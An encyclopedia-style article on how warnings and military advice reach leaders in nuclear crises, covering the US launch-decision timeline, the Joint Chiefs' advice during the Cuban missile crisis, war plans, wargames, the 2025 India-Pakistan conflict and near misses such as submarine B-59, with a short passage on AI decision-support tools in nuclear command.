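# Military advice and decision-support systems in nuclear crises

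## How information and advice reach a leader in a nuclear crisis

A leader in a nuclear crisis relies mostly on what other people report when making decisions. Satellites and radars pick up signals, analysts interpret them, officers turn the result into an assessment and a set of options, and the leader hears a summary, usually over a voice or video link. Military advice consists of the assessments, options and recommendations that officers and their staffs give the political leader.

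A state detects attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders to its forces through a system of people, procedures, sensors and links usually called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. In *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, Cortino and Murphy (2026) trace the American system's piecemeal growth from a line of Arctic radars that the United States and Canada developed in 1955 to detect Soviet bombers, through missile-warning radars in 1961, to infrared satellites in the 1970s. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of about 250 systems now in use on the ground, in the air and in space. The design has to satisfy two conflicting requirements, that the president's launch order always gets through and that no weapon ever goes off without one.

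More is publicly known about the United States' procedures than about those of any other nuclear state, so it is the best example for tracing a single warning from the first signal to the final order.

### From sensor to order

Strategic warning is a judgement that an opponent is preparing to attack. It rests on intelligence, such as reports that mobile missiles have left their bases, and may come days before any launch. Tactical warning is a report, usually from satellites or radar, that an attack is under way, and it leaves a leader minutes to respond.

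In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of fast launch procedures, reconstructs what would follow a tactical warning of a Russian attack. He counts from when the Russian missiles leave the ground.

| Minutes after launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missiles' hot exhaust and send the data to several warning centres at once |
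| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America: none, medium or high |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial advisers into an emergency conference |
| 9 to 10 | The commander of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat, the options and their consequences, and recommends one |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and computers update the predicted impact areas |
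| 10 to 17 | The president hears updates and deliberates |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president gives the chosen option to the Pentagon's war room and authenticates with a personal code |
| 18 to 20 | The war room formats the launch order and transmits it |
| 20 to 22 | Crews check the order's codes, then target and unlock their missiles |
| 22 to 27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode on US territory |

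Two teams make the first assessment. One sits at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, and the other at Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for US nuclear forces. They have about three minutes to make it after the first satellite data arrive.

*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested, describes several checks that take place before a signal is declared an attack. Analysts weigh the data against the international situation. Two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, must both register the event. A conference then pools whatever else the participants know. In Blair's timetable, however, the radars report between minutes 10 and 15, after the commander's briefing, so a president could hear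 of an attack and a recommended response when only satellites have detected it. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study of US NC3 modernisation, likewise allows that satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president.

Hays describes conferences that come in stages, each with its own script. Early sessions assess the warning data, missile attack conferences coordinate a response as the evidence gets stronger, and execution conferences oversee the sending of orders. Officers can end a conference as soon as they conclude that the warning was false, and Chambers and colleagues report that much of the conference traffic never involves the president.

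If the president does join, the briefing takes about a minute in Blair's account. It draws on plans that Strategic Command wrote long before. A military aide who stays close to the president carries a satchel, the "football", which reportedly holds a book of these plans. The president can pick one or, if time permits, ask Strategic Command for an alternative. Chambers and colleagues expect prepared plans to dominate when time is shortest. The president would then be choosing from options that staff officers had settled on in peacetime, without knowing what the crisis would be.

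To order a launch, the president reads identification codes from a card called the "biscuit". The message that then goes to submarines, bombers and missile crews is about half the length of a tweet. It contains the chosen option, the launch time, unlock codes and codes that prove the message is genuine. No one can recall the missiles after they are launched.

Estimates vary on how much of the half hour the president would have to decide. Blair's timetable allows seven minutes after the first briefing. The Congressional Research Service's summary of launch authority cites analysts who put the figure at less than ten. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, leaves "at best 2-3 minutes" once officers have established that an attack is real. The figures conflict less than they seem to, because Lewis starts counting later than Blair. If the radars confirm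 the attack only at minute 15, a president on Blair's schedule who waits for them has two minutes left.

All of this assumes missiles launched from Russian territory. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* gives a flight time of 15 minutes for missiles from submarines closer to the coast. On Blair's schedule, those would land before the president makes a decision. Blair also expects US sensors to miss stealthy submarine-launched cruise missiles for their whole flight.

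Chambers and colleagues argue that a crisis doesn't lead automatically from alarm to launch. Assessment and planning alternate, each changing the other, and an order to use nuclear weapons is one possible outcome, not the default. This description fits a crisis that unfolds over hours or days, when the National Security Council can meet and planners can rewrite options. It fits the case in the table less well, because the conference system has to let a president decide quickly when missiles are in the air, as the same study confirms.

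### Who decides and who advises

Only the president can authorise the use of US nuclear weapons. This authority comes from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president needs no one's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers must obey orders that are legal and come from a competent authority. Doubts about legality, such as whether a strike is proportionate, would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

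The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is by law the president's principal military adviser but commands no forces. General Mark Milley, then chairman, told Congress in 2021 that the chairman is in the "chain of communication", not the chain of command, and would join the decision conference to help authenticate a nuclear launch order and make sure the president was fully informed.

In Blair's description of the conference, the chairman has a smaller role. The chairman, the defence secretary and other senior advisers take part if they get on the line in time, which they sometimes fail to do in exercises and real events, and they stay silent unless the president asks for their views. The defence secretary's absence from the launch sequence looks odd because the ordinary chain of command runs from the president through the secretary to the combatant commanders. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair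 (2020) says the probable explanation is that the statute setting out this chain also lets the president direct otherwise.

The commander of Strategic Command is the adviser in the strongest position. The commander's staff writes the plans, one of the two warning teams works at the same headquarters, and the commander presents the options and recommends one. Admiral Richard Correll has held the post since December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

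Before confirmation, Correll answered written questions from senators, published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. Asked what should weigh in a recommendation to use strategic forces, Correll said it was hard to be precise without a specific situation, but named the president's national security objectives, the posture of US forces, the consequences of using them compared with not using them, and the expected effects on the vital interests of the United States and its allies. Any recommendation would also have to comply with the law of armed conflict. The list covers the consequences of restraint but doesn't mention the reliability of the warning, although that may fall under the "all relevant factors" that Correll also promised to consider. The answer is a nominee's statement of principle and doesn't show how advisers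 have behaved in real crises.

### Five functions, and the software in them

US doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, gives the official definitions:

- Force management covers the assignment, training, deployment, maintenance and supply of nuclear forces.
- Planning is the development and modification of plans for using nuclear weapons.
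- Situation monitoring means collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets and events of interest.
- Decision-making comprises the assessment, review and consultation that come before any use.
- Force direction puts the decision into effect, including decisions to stop an operation or to disable weapons.

Software is most visibly used in situation monitoring. Computers calculate where missiles will land, and sensor-fusion programs merge readings from several instruments into one picture. These programs must distinguish real launches from decoys, atmospheric effects and signals planted by an intruder. Human analysts then interpret the output. In force direction, machines encrypt the launch order and send it over several radio and satellite links at once.

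In 2019, Chambers and colleagues found surprisingly little computer support for decision-making in a nuclear crisis. In the most urgent cases, a president would have had a voice or video conference but nothing like the computer models that support decisions about hurricanes. The Pentagon had approved requirements for a tool to fill that gap in 2018, and the Air Force was leading its development. Public information is most limited on planning and force management, where accounts describe the tasks but give little detail about the programs.

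Nuclear operations have used automation and AI for decades, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025). Further use is planned. Hays quotes General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor, telling the Senate in March 2025 that Strategic Command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making".

The Air Force set out to build a decision-support system, which gathers, sorts, assesses or presents information or options for a person who decides, but does not give the order. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers AI versions that go as far as generating recommendations for commanders at every level. An automatic launch system, by contrast, would issue the order, or fire, once sensor readings met conditions that someone had set in advance, with nobody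 deciding at the time. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Most such weapons are conventional, and a state could own many of them while a human still made every nuclear decision.

A president can ignore a decision-support system, but influence that nobody notices is a harder problem. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, worries less about machines inside nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) than about AI in the intelligence and surveillance systems that supply it with information. An analyst might use a language model (an AI system, trained on text, that answers questions and drafts assessments) for routine work, and its output could pass from one assessment into the next until it reached nuclear planners without being labeled as AI-generated.

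### Escalation and launch on warning

Escalation is a rise in the scale or intensity of a conflict, and it can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. In deliberate escalation, the leader intends the effect, as when a state losing a conventional war fires one nuclear weapon to force a halt. Inadvertent escalation results from deliberate acts whose effect on the opponent was not intended or foreseen. Hays gives the example of US communications satellites that serve nuclear forces but carry mostly conventional traffic. An enemy might attack them to hamper a conventional campaign, and Washington might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear one. Accidental escalation starts with an error or a malfunction, such as a technical fault that launches a missile.

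A launch in response to a false alarm fits these categories poorly, because the leader intends the launch but wrongly believes that an attack is under way. Writers on the subject commonly call the result accidental nuclear war.

Launch on warning means launching a retaliatory strike after sensors report incoming missiles and before they land. The option matters mainly for land-based missiles, because silos cannot move and their locations are known, whereas bombers can take off and submarines are hard to find. The National Security Archive (2019) published declassified documents including a 1968 Air Force history that describes launch on warning as the best military response to Soviet submarine missiles that threatened the silos. The option later entered the US war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

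Terms for the timing of a retaliatory launch are inconsistent across sources. Lewis uses "launch under attack" for a launch before any warhead lands, whereas Hays reserves the phrase for a launch after the first detonations. Hays contrasts both kinds of launch with "ride out", which means absorbing the whole strike before responding. Chambers and colleagues replaced the older terms with "employ before destruction".

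According to Chambers and colleagues, several administrations have kept the option to launch before an attack lands, while declining to rely on it for deterrence. They argue for keeping it because Russia cannot count on destroying US missiles in their silos if the missiles might already have been launched. They also think a president would rarely feel much pressure to use it, because submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate later. The main disagreement is over the command system, which Blair and other critics consider acutely vulnerable. Surviving submarines are of little use if no order can reach them, and a president who expected to lose contact with the forces would have a reason to act on the warning. Chambers and colleagues concede this and recommend a sturdier command system. Riding out the attack would remove most of the danger from false alarms, but even one detonation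 on US territory would be catastrophic, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* acknowledges.

Launch on warning makes the earliest assessments important because the leader must decide using only sensor data and other people's interpretation of it, without the proof that explosions would give a leader who rode out the attack. The assessment at minute 4 determines whether the president hears of the event at all, and the recommendation at minute 9 may come before radar data are available. If either is wrong, the people on the call have until about minute 17 to discover the error.

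### Other nuclear states

Public evidence about other countries is less complete and mostly concerns who decides, not how a warning would reach them. Russia's published doctrine, revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. It includes reliable data on incoming ballistic missiles among the conditions for nuclear use, which leaves room for launch on warning. China traditionally planned to retaliate only after absorbing a strike, but the US Defense Department reported in December 2025 that China was continuing to move towards launch on warning. Chinese strategists disagree about the merits of launch on warning, and some outside analysts think that having less time to decide would shift power from the Communist Party's leaders to the army.

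Britain has an arrangement that does not depend on a warning system. The prime minister writes "letters of last resort" to the captains of the missile submarines, with instructions in case all communications are lost. Any advice on that choice comes in peacetime, without the time pressure of a crisis. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar.

On paper, India and Pakistan both give the decision to a committee. An Indian government statement of 2003 gives a political council under the prime minister the sole power to authorise nuclear use, while a second council under the national security adviser supplies information and carries out orders. Pakistan's National Command Authority, also under the prime minister, includes both ministers and service chiefs. Neither government has published a timetable like Blair's, but theirs would be shorter because the two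 countries are so close together. Hays estimates that a regional missile attack would come with only minutes of warning.

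## What military advisers recommend, and why

Advisers in slower crises supply an assessment, a set of options and a recommendation, just as the commander who briefs the president does in a launch conference. Each of the three can influence a decision without anyone giving an order.

Leaders can resist a recommendation more easily than an assessment or a menu of options, because they know that someone is urging a course of action. An assessment influences them less openly. If analysts report that enemy missiles will be ready to fire tomorrow rather than next month, the leader has less time for diplomacy, even though nobody has advised haste. A menu influences the decision mostly through the options it omits. When staff officers have planned only large attacks, a president who wants a small one has to wait for a new plan, order a large attack or order none.

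### The Joint Chiefs and Cuba

In October 1962, US reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy secretly taped many of the discussions that followed, and *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) provides annotated transcripts. Few other records show so directly what officers told a leader in a nuclear crisis.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services and their chairman, wanted an attack from the start. On 16 October, the day Kennedy learned of the missiles, they agreed it should hit all significant military targets in Cuba, not only the missiles, according to an editorial note with the JFK Library (1996) transcript. Three days later they went to the White House to recommend a massive air strike without warning. They disagreed about an invasion, which their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, resisted.

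Kennedy opened that meeting by explaining why he found every option bad. If the United States attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union could seize West Berlin in return, leaving him no response except nuclear weapons. European allies would blame Washington for losing the city over an island they cared little about. If he did nothing, the Soviets would finish installing the missiles and then press him on Berlin anyway.

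General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief, disagreed about Berlin, arguing that the Soviets would push harder there if the United States held back in Cuba. He said they had backed down before when the United States stood firm, as in Lebanon in 1958. He expected a blockade to lead to war on worse terms and called it "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". Admiral George Anderson of the Navy pointed out that a blockade would bring an immediate confrontation with Soviet-bloc ships and do nothing about weapons already on the island. General Earle Wheeler of the Army judged that combining an air strike, a blockade and an invasion was the lowest-risk way to protect Americans from a missile attack.

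General David Shoup of the Marines was the only one who found it hard to see how the public would accept a war over Cuba. A much larger Soviet force had been able to hit the United States for many months, and Washington had not attacked Russia. Shoup still concluded that removing the threat would take a large and decisive operation. After Kennedy left the room, the tape recorded Shoup complaining bitterly about doing such things piecemeal.

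Several of the assessments behind this advice were weak. LeMay warned that under a blockade the mobile missiles would be hidden in the woods. Naftali and Zelikow note that the missiles and their equipment were far too big to hide there, which US officials realised only some days later. LeMay also thought he could guarantee hitting the missiles, although Taylor had begun by admitting that a strike might miss some. Kennedy had a report that two sites were already operational and worried that time was running out. Taylor had not seen the report, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought it highly questionable.

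The most serious gap concerned nuclear warheads. Photo analysts had seen what looked like a storage site for them, but the CIA never located a warhead in Cuba during the crisis. Nobody at the meeting knew that the Soviet troops there also had tactical nuclear weapons, which they could have used against an invasion force. American officials learned this only decades later. When Anderson listed the threats to the US naval base at Guantánamo, he described the short-range cruise missiles on the island as mainly for coastal defence. Wheeler therefore did not account for the possibility of a nuclear attack on the landing force when he called his recommended course "lowest-risk".

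### Why Kennedy chose the blockade

Kennedy relied on a group of mostly civilian advisers, later known as the ExComm, and they were divided too. On 19 October McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said he had switched overnight from favouring no action to favouring an air strike. Former secretary of state Dean Acheson, treasury secretary Douglas Dillon and CIA director John McCone agreed with him. McNamara opposed them. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, said that a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor was "not in our traditions" and wanted action that gave the Soviets a chance to pull back.

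The advisers then moved from arguing over recommendations to developing the options. At the suggestion of Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, the civilian group split into teams to work out the blockade and the air strike in detail. McNamara observed that the Chiefs had discussed the strike with the president only "in very general terms", and asked them to prepare both options, including the targets and the authority that commanders would need.

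Naftali and Zelikow think the Chiefs' arguments may have made Kennedy less sure of the blockade, although Bundy's change of mind may have had the same effect. Kennedy asked Bundy to keep the air strike as an option. Over the weekend he settled on the blockade, and he announced it on 22 October.

Kennedy's reasons for choosing a blockade over an air strike are mostly on the tape of 19 October. He wanted to avoid uncontrolled escalation to nuclear war, and he thought Moscow would have to react if the United States killed many Russians. He also thought the missiles in Cuba added to an existing danger, since Soviet submarines, bombers and long-range missiles could already destroy American cities. A blockade killed nobody at the outset, and he could still order an air strike if it failed. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised not to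 invade Cuba and privately agreed to withdraw US missiles from Turkey.

The Chiefs had more confidence in their plan than their information justified. Still, the peaceful outcome does not prove that their plan would have ended in nuclear war, and the blockade was also dangerous, as the confrontation with the Soviet submarine B-59 showed.

### Does military advice favour escalation?

People who believe that military advice favours escalation often cite LeMay. Their view combines four claims: that officers turn to force more readily than civilians, that they want to use more of it, that their profession is the reason, and that leaders defer to them. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

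The Cuban missile crisis only partly supports the idea that officers are readier than civilians to use force. All the Chiefs backed an attack, but so did the civilians Acheson, Dillon, McCone and, by 19 October, Bundy. *Nuclear Crises, 1961–1963*, a chapter on the civilian official Paul Nitze, records that he also supported harsher action than President Kennedy took. It also warns against relying on Robert Kennedy's account of the crisis, which was written to make a hero of the president.

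In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises*, the political scientist Richard Betts examined twenty American decisions on whether to intervene and ten on whether to escalate, in crises that included Korea, Berlin, Cuba and Vietnam. He found officers no more uniformly eager to intervene than civilians, and the services often disagreed with each other. Once the United States had committed itself, officers more consistently wanted greater force and fewer limits on it.

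In 1954 General Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief, opposed going to war in Indochina, while the chairman of the Joint Chiefs favoured air strikes to save the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. Ridgway had commanded in Korea and expected air strikes to lead to a costly ground war. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, General Maxwell Taylor wanted a surprise air strike but told Kennedy that the Berlin problem had made him less enthusiastic about invading Cuba.

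Once force is going to be used, military advisers often have practical reasons for demanding more of it. Kennedy distinguished between attacking only the missiles in Cuba, attacking the aircraft as well, and invading, and he expected a different Soviet reaction to each. LeMay opposed attacking the missiles alone. He argued that if the United States left Cuba's aircraft, radars and communications intact, the aircraft could strike the south-eastern United States and attack American reconnaissance planes. His argument was militarily reasonable, but it also removed the most limited attack from Kennedy's options.

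Scott Sagan, another political scientist, attributes such preferences to the interests of military organisations. He argues that officers favour offensive plans because whoever attacks first can follow a prepared routine and make the enemy react, while a defender has to improvise. Because officers spend their careers preparing for war, they also tend to think it more likely than civilians do and to give less weight to its political costs. Shoup's complaint about piecemeal action fits this account well.

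Advisers' assigned role may shape their advice as much as their profession does, however. In a June 1961 memorandum on the Chiefs' duties, reprinted in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy*, Kennedy asked them to fit military needs into the wider situation. Yet on the 1962 tape Taylor, Anderson and Wheeler all give their advice "from a military point of view", and Taylor admits that the Chiefs had never settled their position on the political side. A civilian asked to answer only the military question might have given similar advice.

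Civilians also differ among themselves. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reports that in 1950s political-military games at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons while social scientists held back. Public opinion also has an effect. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) summarises a survey experiment in which public support made British parliamentarians and US and British government employees more willing to endorse nuclear first use against a state without nuclear weapons. LeMay appealed to public opinion when he told Kennedy that many Americans would think a blockade a weak response.

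The idea that leaders defer to their military advisers has the least support. Kennedy rejected a unanimous recommendation to attack. Betts found that officers had the most influence when they advised against force, which makes sense because a president who overruled that advice would have to order an operation that its own commanders expected to fail.

Some officers have also proposed ways out of a crisis. In February 2019 India bombed a site in Pakistan after a suicide attack in Kashmir, and Pakistan shot down an Indian aircraft and captured its pilot. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, report that Pakistan's army chief proposed releasing the pilot and the prime minister agreed. Moeed Yusuf later served as Pakistan's national security adviser, and the paper presents Pakistan's conduct favourably. India's envoy at the time, Ajay Bisaria, attributes the release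 to an Indian threat to fire missiles. The army chief may have been both prudent and under pressure.

The original claim holds only in a narrower form. Officers tend to ask for more force after a leader has decided to use some, and their reasons are partly sound. A leader who has not yet decided cannot assume that officers will favour war.

### How the war plan limited a president's choices

The first unified American nuclear war plan was the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62. Kennedy received a briefing on it on 13 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The text of the briefing, *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1961), presents the plan as the best use of American nuclear forces in an initial attack on the "Sino-Soviet Bloc". Sagan's *SIOP-62* (1987) made the briefing available to scholars.

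Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, criticised the plan that same month. He described it as essentially a plan for retaliation, whose size depended on how much warning the United States had (Kaysen, 1961). With an hour's warning, nearly 900 bombers and missiles could deliver almost 1,500 weapons, and with 28 hours, about 2,300 could deliver some 3,400. All the options used a single target list that mixed air and missile bases with cities, in China as well as the Soviet Union. They differed in how far down the list the attack went and how many weapons fell on each target.

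A president therefore had several options on paper but little choice about the purpose of an attack. He could not use the plan to answer a Soviet move on Berlin with a strike on a few military targets. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) cites American estimates from the period of 108 million Soviet deaths, 104 million Chinese deaths and 2.3 million Polish deaths.

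Nuclear war planners set a required probability of destroying each target, reportedly as high as 97 per cent for the first 200, and assigned extra weapons until they reached it. Their plan could therefore cause a huge number of deaths without anyone wanting that outcome. The resulting radiation would have exceeded the Joint Chiefs' dosage limits, according to the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*. Planners made each calculation to be sure of destroying a target, but together the calculations left the president with a choice between enormous attacks.

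As an alternative to SIOP-62, Kaysen proposed a small surprise attack on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States. It would have killed far fewer people, but it was also a first strike, and the lower death toll might have made it easier for a president to order. Having more options can tempt a leader to act when they would otherwise have waited, even though it can also let them use less force.

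A revised plan, SIOP-63, took effect in August 1962 and was in force during the Cuban crisis, according to a note accompanying the Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964). It gave the president more ability to hold back attacks on cities. In 1974 the Nixon administration called for plans for much smaller strikes, known as limited options. Presidents Carter and Reagan issued further targeting directives, which the National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020) describes as attempts to give planners high-level direction.

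Limited options let a president use a few nuclear weapons for a particular purpose and keep the rest in reserve. Supporters argue that this makes deterrence more credible, because an enemy may not believe that a president would destroy whole countries over a local attack. Critics reply that an option which looks manageable is easier to choose, and that the fighting will stay limited only if the enemy recognises the restraint and reciprocates. The debate revived in 2018, when the Pentagon announced a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles.

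A 1983 wargame gave the critics an example of experienced people failing to keep a nuclear war limited. The players included Caspar Weinberger, then defence secretary. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games* (2024) retells an account in which the Soviet side attacked Germany with chemical and biological weapons, and NATO replied with small nuclear weapons meant to keep the war under control. The Soviets escalated slightly, NATO responded, and although the players meant well, the exchange escalated beyond their control. One game can't show how often this would happen.

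### What officials did in wargames

The historical record contains very few real decisions about nuclear use, so Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examines the records of 26 American political-military wargames held between 1958 and 1972. Senior officials and officers debated what to do in an invented crisis and afterwards explained their decisions in recorded discussions. The opponents included both nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states.

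The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Pauly searched the records of the games for the reasons they gave and sorted these into five kinds. *Article Review 120* (Ludvik 2019) reports how many games contained each kind. Some games contained several.

| Reason for not using nuclear weapons | Games in which players gave it |
|---|---|
| Deterrence: fear of retaliation | 12 |
| Practicality: no military need for them | 9 |
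| Reputation: damage to the country's standing | 8 |
| Ethics: use would be wrong | 3 |
| Precedent: use would break a tradition | 1 |

In one game, DETEX, the designers tried to make small tactical nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible, but the players still did not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks. In another, EPSILON 72, a participant reported that nobody, "military and civilian alike", saw a real role for nuclear weapons in the limited fighting they faced.

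Ludvik finds the study valuable but questions how much can be concluded from the counts, partly because the players knew that nobody would die. He also considers about a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions debatable. For example, Pauly codes the EPSILON 72 discussion only as deterrence, although the players also said they had no use for the weapons. The study describes many scenarios in only a few words, so readers cannot tell whether restraint was surprising. One is described only as a "Poland crisis", where restraint may not be surprising because NATO stayed out of the real Soviet interventions in Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

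Ludvik considers two results solid. Moral objections to nuclear weapons were rare in the discussions, which counts against the view that a taboo held policymakers back. The officials were also much more cautious than the Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s, so surveys and games with ordinary participants may overstate how willing real advisers are to use nuclear weapons. Researchers who compare language models with human experts also have to decide which people to use as the human standard.

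Pauly's results also help explain the Cuban case. Officers can be eager to use conventional force while wanting to avoid nuclear use, and in 1962 the Joint Chiefs recommended a conventional attack. Their advice was dangerous because the other side might have responded with weapons the Chiefs did not know about.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. A week later Prime Minister Narendra Modi gave the armed forces "complete operational freedom" over the method, targets and timing of a response, as Yusuf and Zeb recount. Four days of fighting began on 7 May.

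The political scientist Christopher Clary reconstructed the conflict in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). India began by hitting nine sites it linked to terrorism, avoiding Pakistani military targets to show restraint. It probably lost several aircraft that day. Clary suggests that a wider attack on Pakistan's air defences might have protected them, but would also have killed soldiers and undercut the message of restraint. LeMay had warned Kennedy about this kind of problem, where a strike limited for political reasons can leave the enemy's defences intact.

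Later rounds were less restrained. India accused Pakistan of sending drones on the night of 7 May and struck air defence radars in reply. Pakistan publicly denied the drone attack, so Pakistanis saw the Indian reply as fresh aggression. By 10 May India had hit at least eleven military sites, including an airbase just over a kilometre from the offices of Pakistan's nuclear operations planners, and Pakistan had fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India for the first time.

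In *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) draws on 30 interviews with experts, former diplomats and former military personnel from the two countries. She concludes that each side saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first and believed it could control escalation, and that this confidence led both to take greater risks with conventional forces. The interviews took place after the crisis had ended without disaster, which may have made it look more controllable than it had felt at the time. They also do not show what serving officers told either prime minister.

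The most alarming report of the conflict came at about 7:30 on the morning of 10 May, Pakistan time. Reuters reported Pakistan's military as saying that Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the committee that decides on nuclear use. By 10:30 the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, had denied it. Malay Mail's *Pakistan's defence minister rejects claims of nuclear discussions after military operation* (2025) quotes him as saying that no meeting had happened, "nor is any such meeting scheduled".

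Yusuf and Zeb write that Sharif cancelled a meeting he had already called. Asif's statement is consistent with this, since he spoke after the report and in the present tense. The military's announcement and the minister's denial are well established, but there is no public evidence that the authority met. Nobody outside the government knows whether Sharif wanted the authority's advice or wanted it publicly known that he had asked for it.

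Pakistan had used its National Command Authority as a signal before. The body met during the 2019 crisis, and Pakistan's military spokesman told reporters, "I hope you know what the National Command Authority means". Pakistan keeps its nuclear doctrine deliberately ambiguous, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) explains, so outsiders have little beyond such public statements to help them interpret a summons. A foreign analyst could read the announcement of a meeting as routine consultation, a bid for American mediation or preparation for nuclear use.

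Washington was already alarmed before the announcement, although accounts of the crisis sometimes conflate the two. At around nine the previous evening, Pakistan time, Vice President JD Vance had telephoned Modi about the risk of escalation, after US officials received intelligence they have not described publicly. Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to Pakistan's army chief, General Asim Munir, sometime before about eight in the morning. Clary thinks Munir may have agreed in that call to seek a ceasefire, and that the announcement could have prompted it, but the order of events is uncertain. That afternoon the two sides' heads of military operations settled the ceasefire over their hotline.

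## Near misses and what stopped them

A near miss is an event that could have led to a nuclear explosion but did not. It is hard to judge whether an event could have done so, because nobody can rerun it. The best available test is how many steps remained before a weapon would have exploded, and whether the same fault would have defeated the checks at those steps.

A false alarm is a warning of attack when there is none. Staff usually dismiss it at the first check, so most false alarms are not near misses by this test. Declassified papers posted by the National Security Archive describe an exercise in which a warning radar's computer treated a simulated target as real. NORAD staff recognised the error at once.

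In a weapons accident, damage or mishandling brings a bomb or missile close to exploding. In January 1961, for example, a US bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Some accidents fit the broad definition of a near miss, but they offer little evidence about how leaders decide because nobody had to judge a warning or give advice.

Brinkmanship means deliberately raising the risk of war to frighten an opponent. Kennedy's blockade of Cuba had an element of this. A near miss can happen during such a contest, but it is a danger the leaders did not choose.

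The five cases below are among the most cited near misses.

| Event | Fault | What people saw | Furthest known preparation | What ended it | Time until it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine B-59, 27 October 1962 | Crew out of contact with Moscow took US signals for an attack | No display; explosions, then low aircraft and gunfire | Disputed order to ready a nuclear torpedo | Officers on board conferred and the captain held back | Unknown |
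| NORAD, 9 November 1979 | Test data entered the live warning system | A mass attack, with over 200 submarine missiles | Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off | Satellites and radars showed no missiles | 6 to 8 minutes |
| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | A computer chip failed | 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020 | Bomber crews started engines; one airborne command post took off | Sensors showed no missiles | 32 minutes |
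| Soviet satellites, 26 September 1983 | Sunlight probably reflected off clouds | One missile, then four more | None known | Stanislav Petrov reported a false alarm; radars saw nothing | About 5 minutes to Petrov's report, by his account |
| Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995 | Notice of the launch did not reach Russian radar crews | One rocket resembling a submarine missile | President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was active | Radar tracking showed it was not heading for Russia | Several minutes |

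### The submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US Navy ships hunting Soviet submarines near the blockade line repeatedly dropped small explosive charges to signal B-59 to surface (Burr and Blanton 2002, *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*). The ships' crews did not know that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. Washington had sent Moscow a description of the signals a few days earlier, but Soviet submariners later said they never received it. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, also points to unreliable communications and failing equipment, and concludes that these pressures might more than once have led commanders to consider using nuclear weapons.

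The famous account comes from Vadim Orlov, a communications intelligence officer aboard B-59, whose recollection appears in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). Orlov remembered the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordering the crew to assemble the nuclear torpedo and shouting, "We will die, but we will sink them all". In his account, Savitsky then controlled his anger and decided to surface after consulting Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and Ivan Maslennikov, the deputy political officer.

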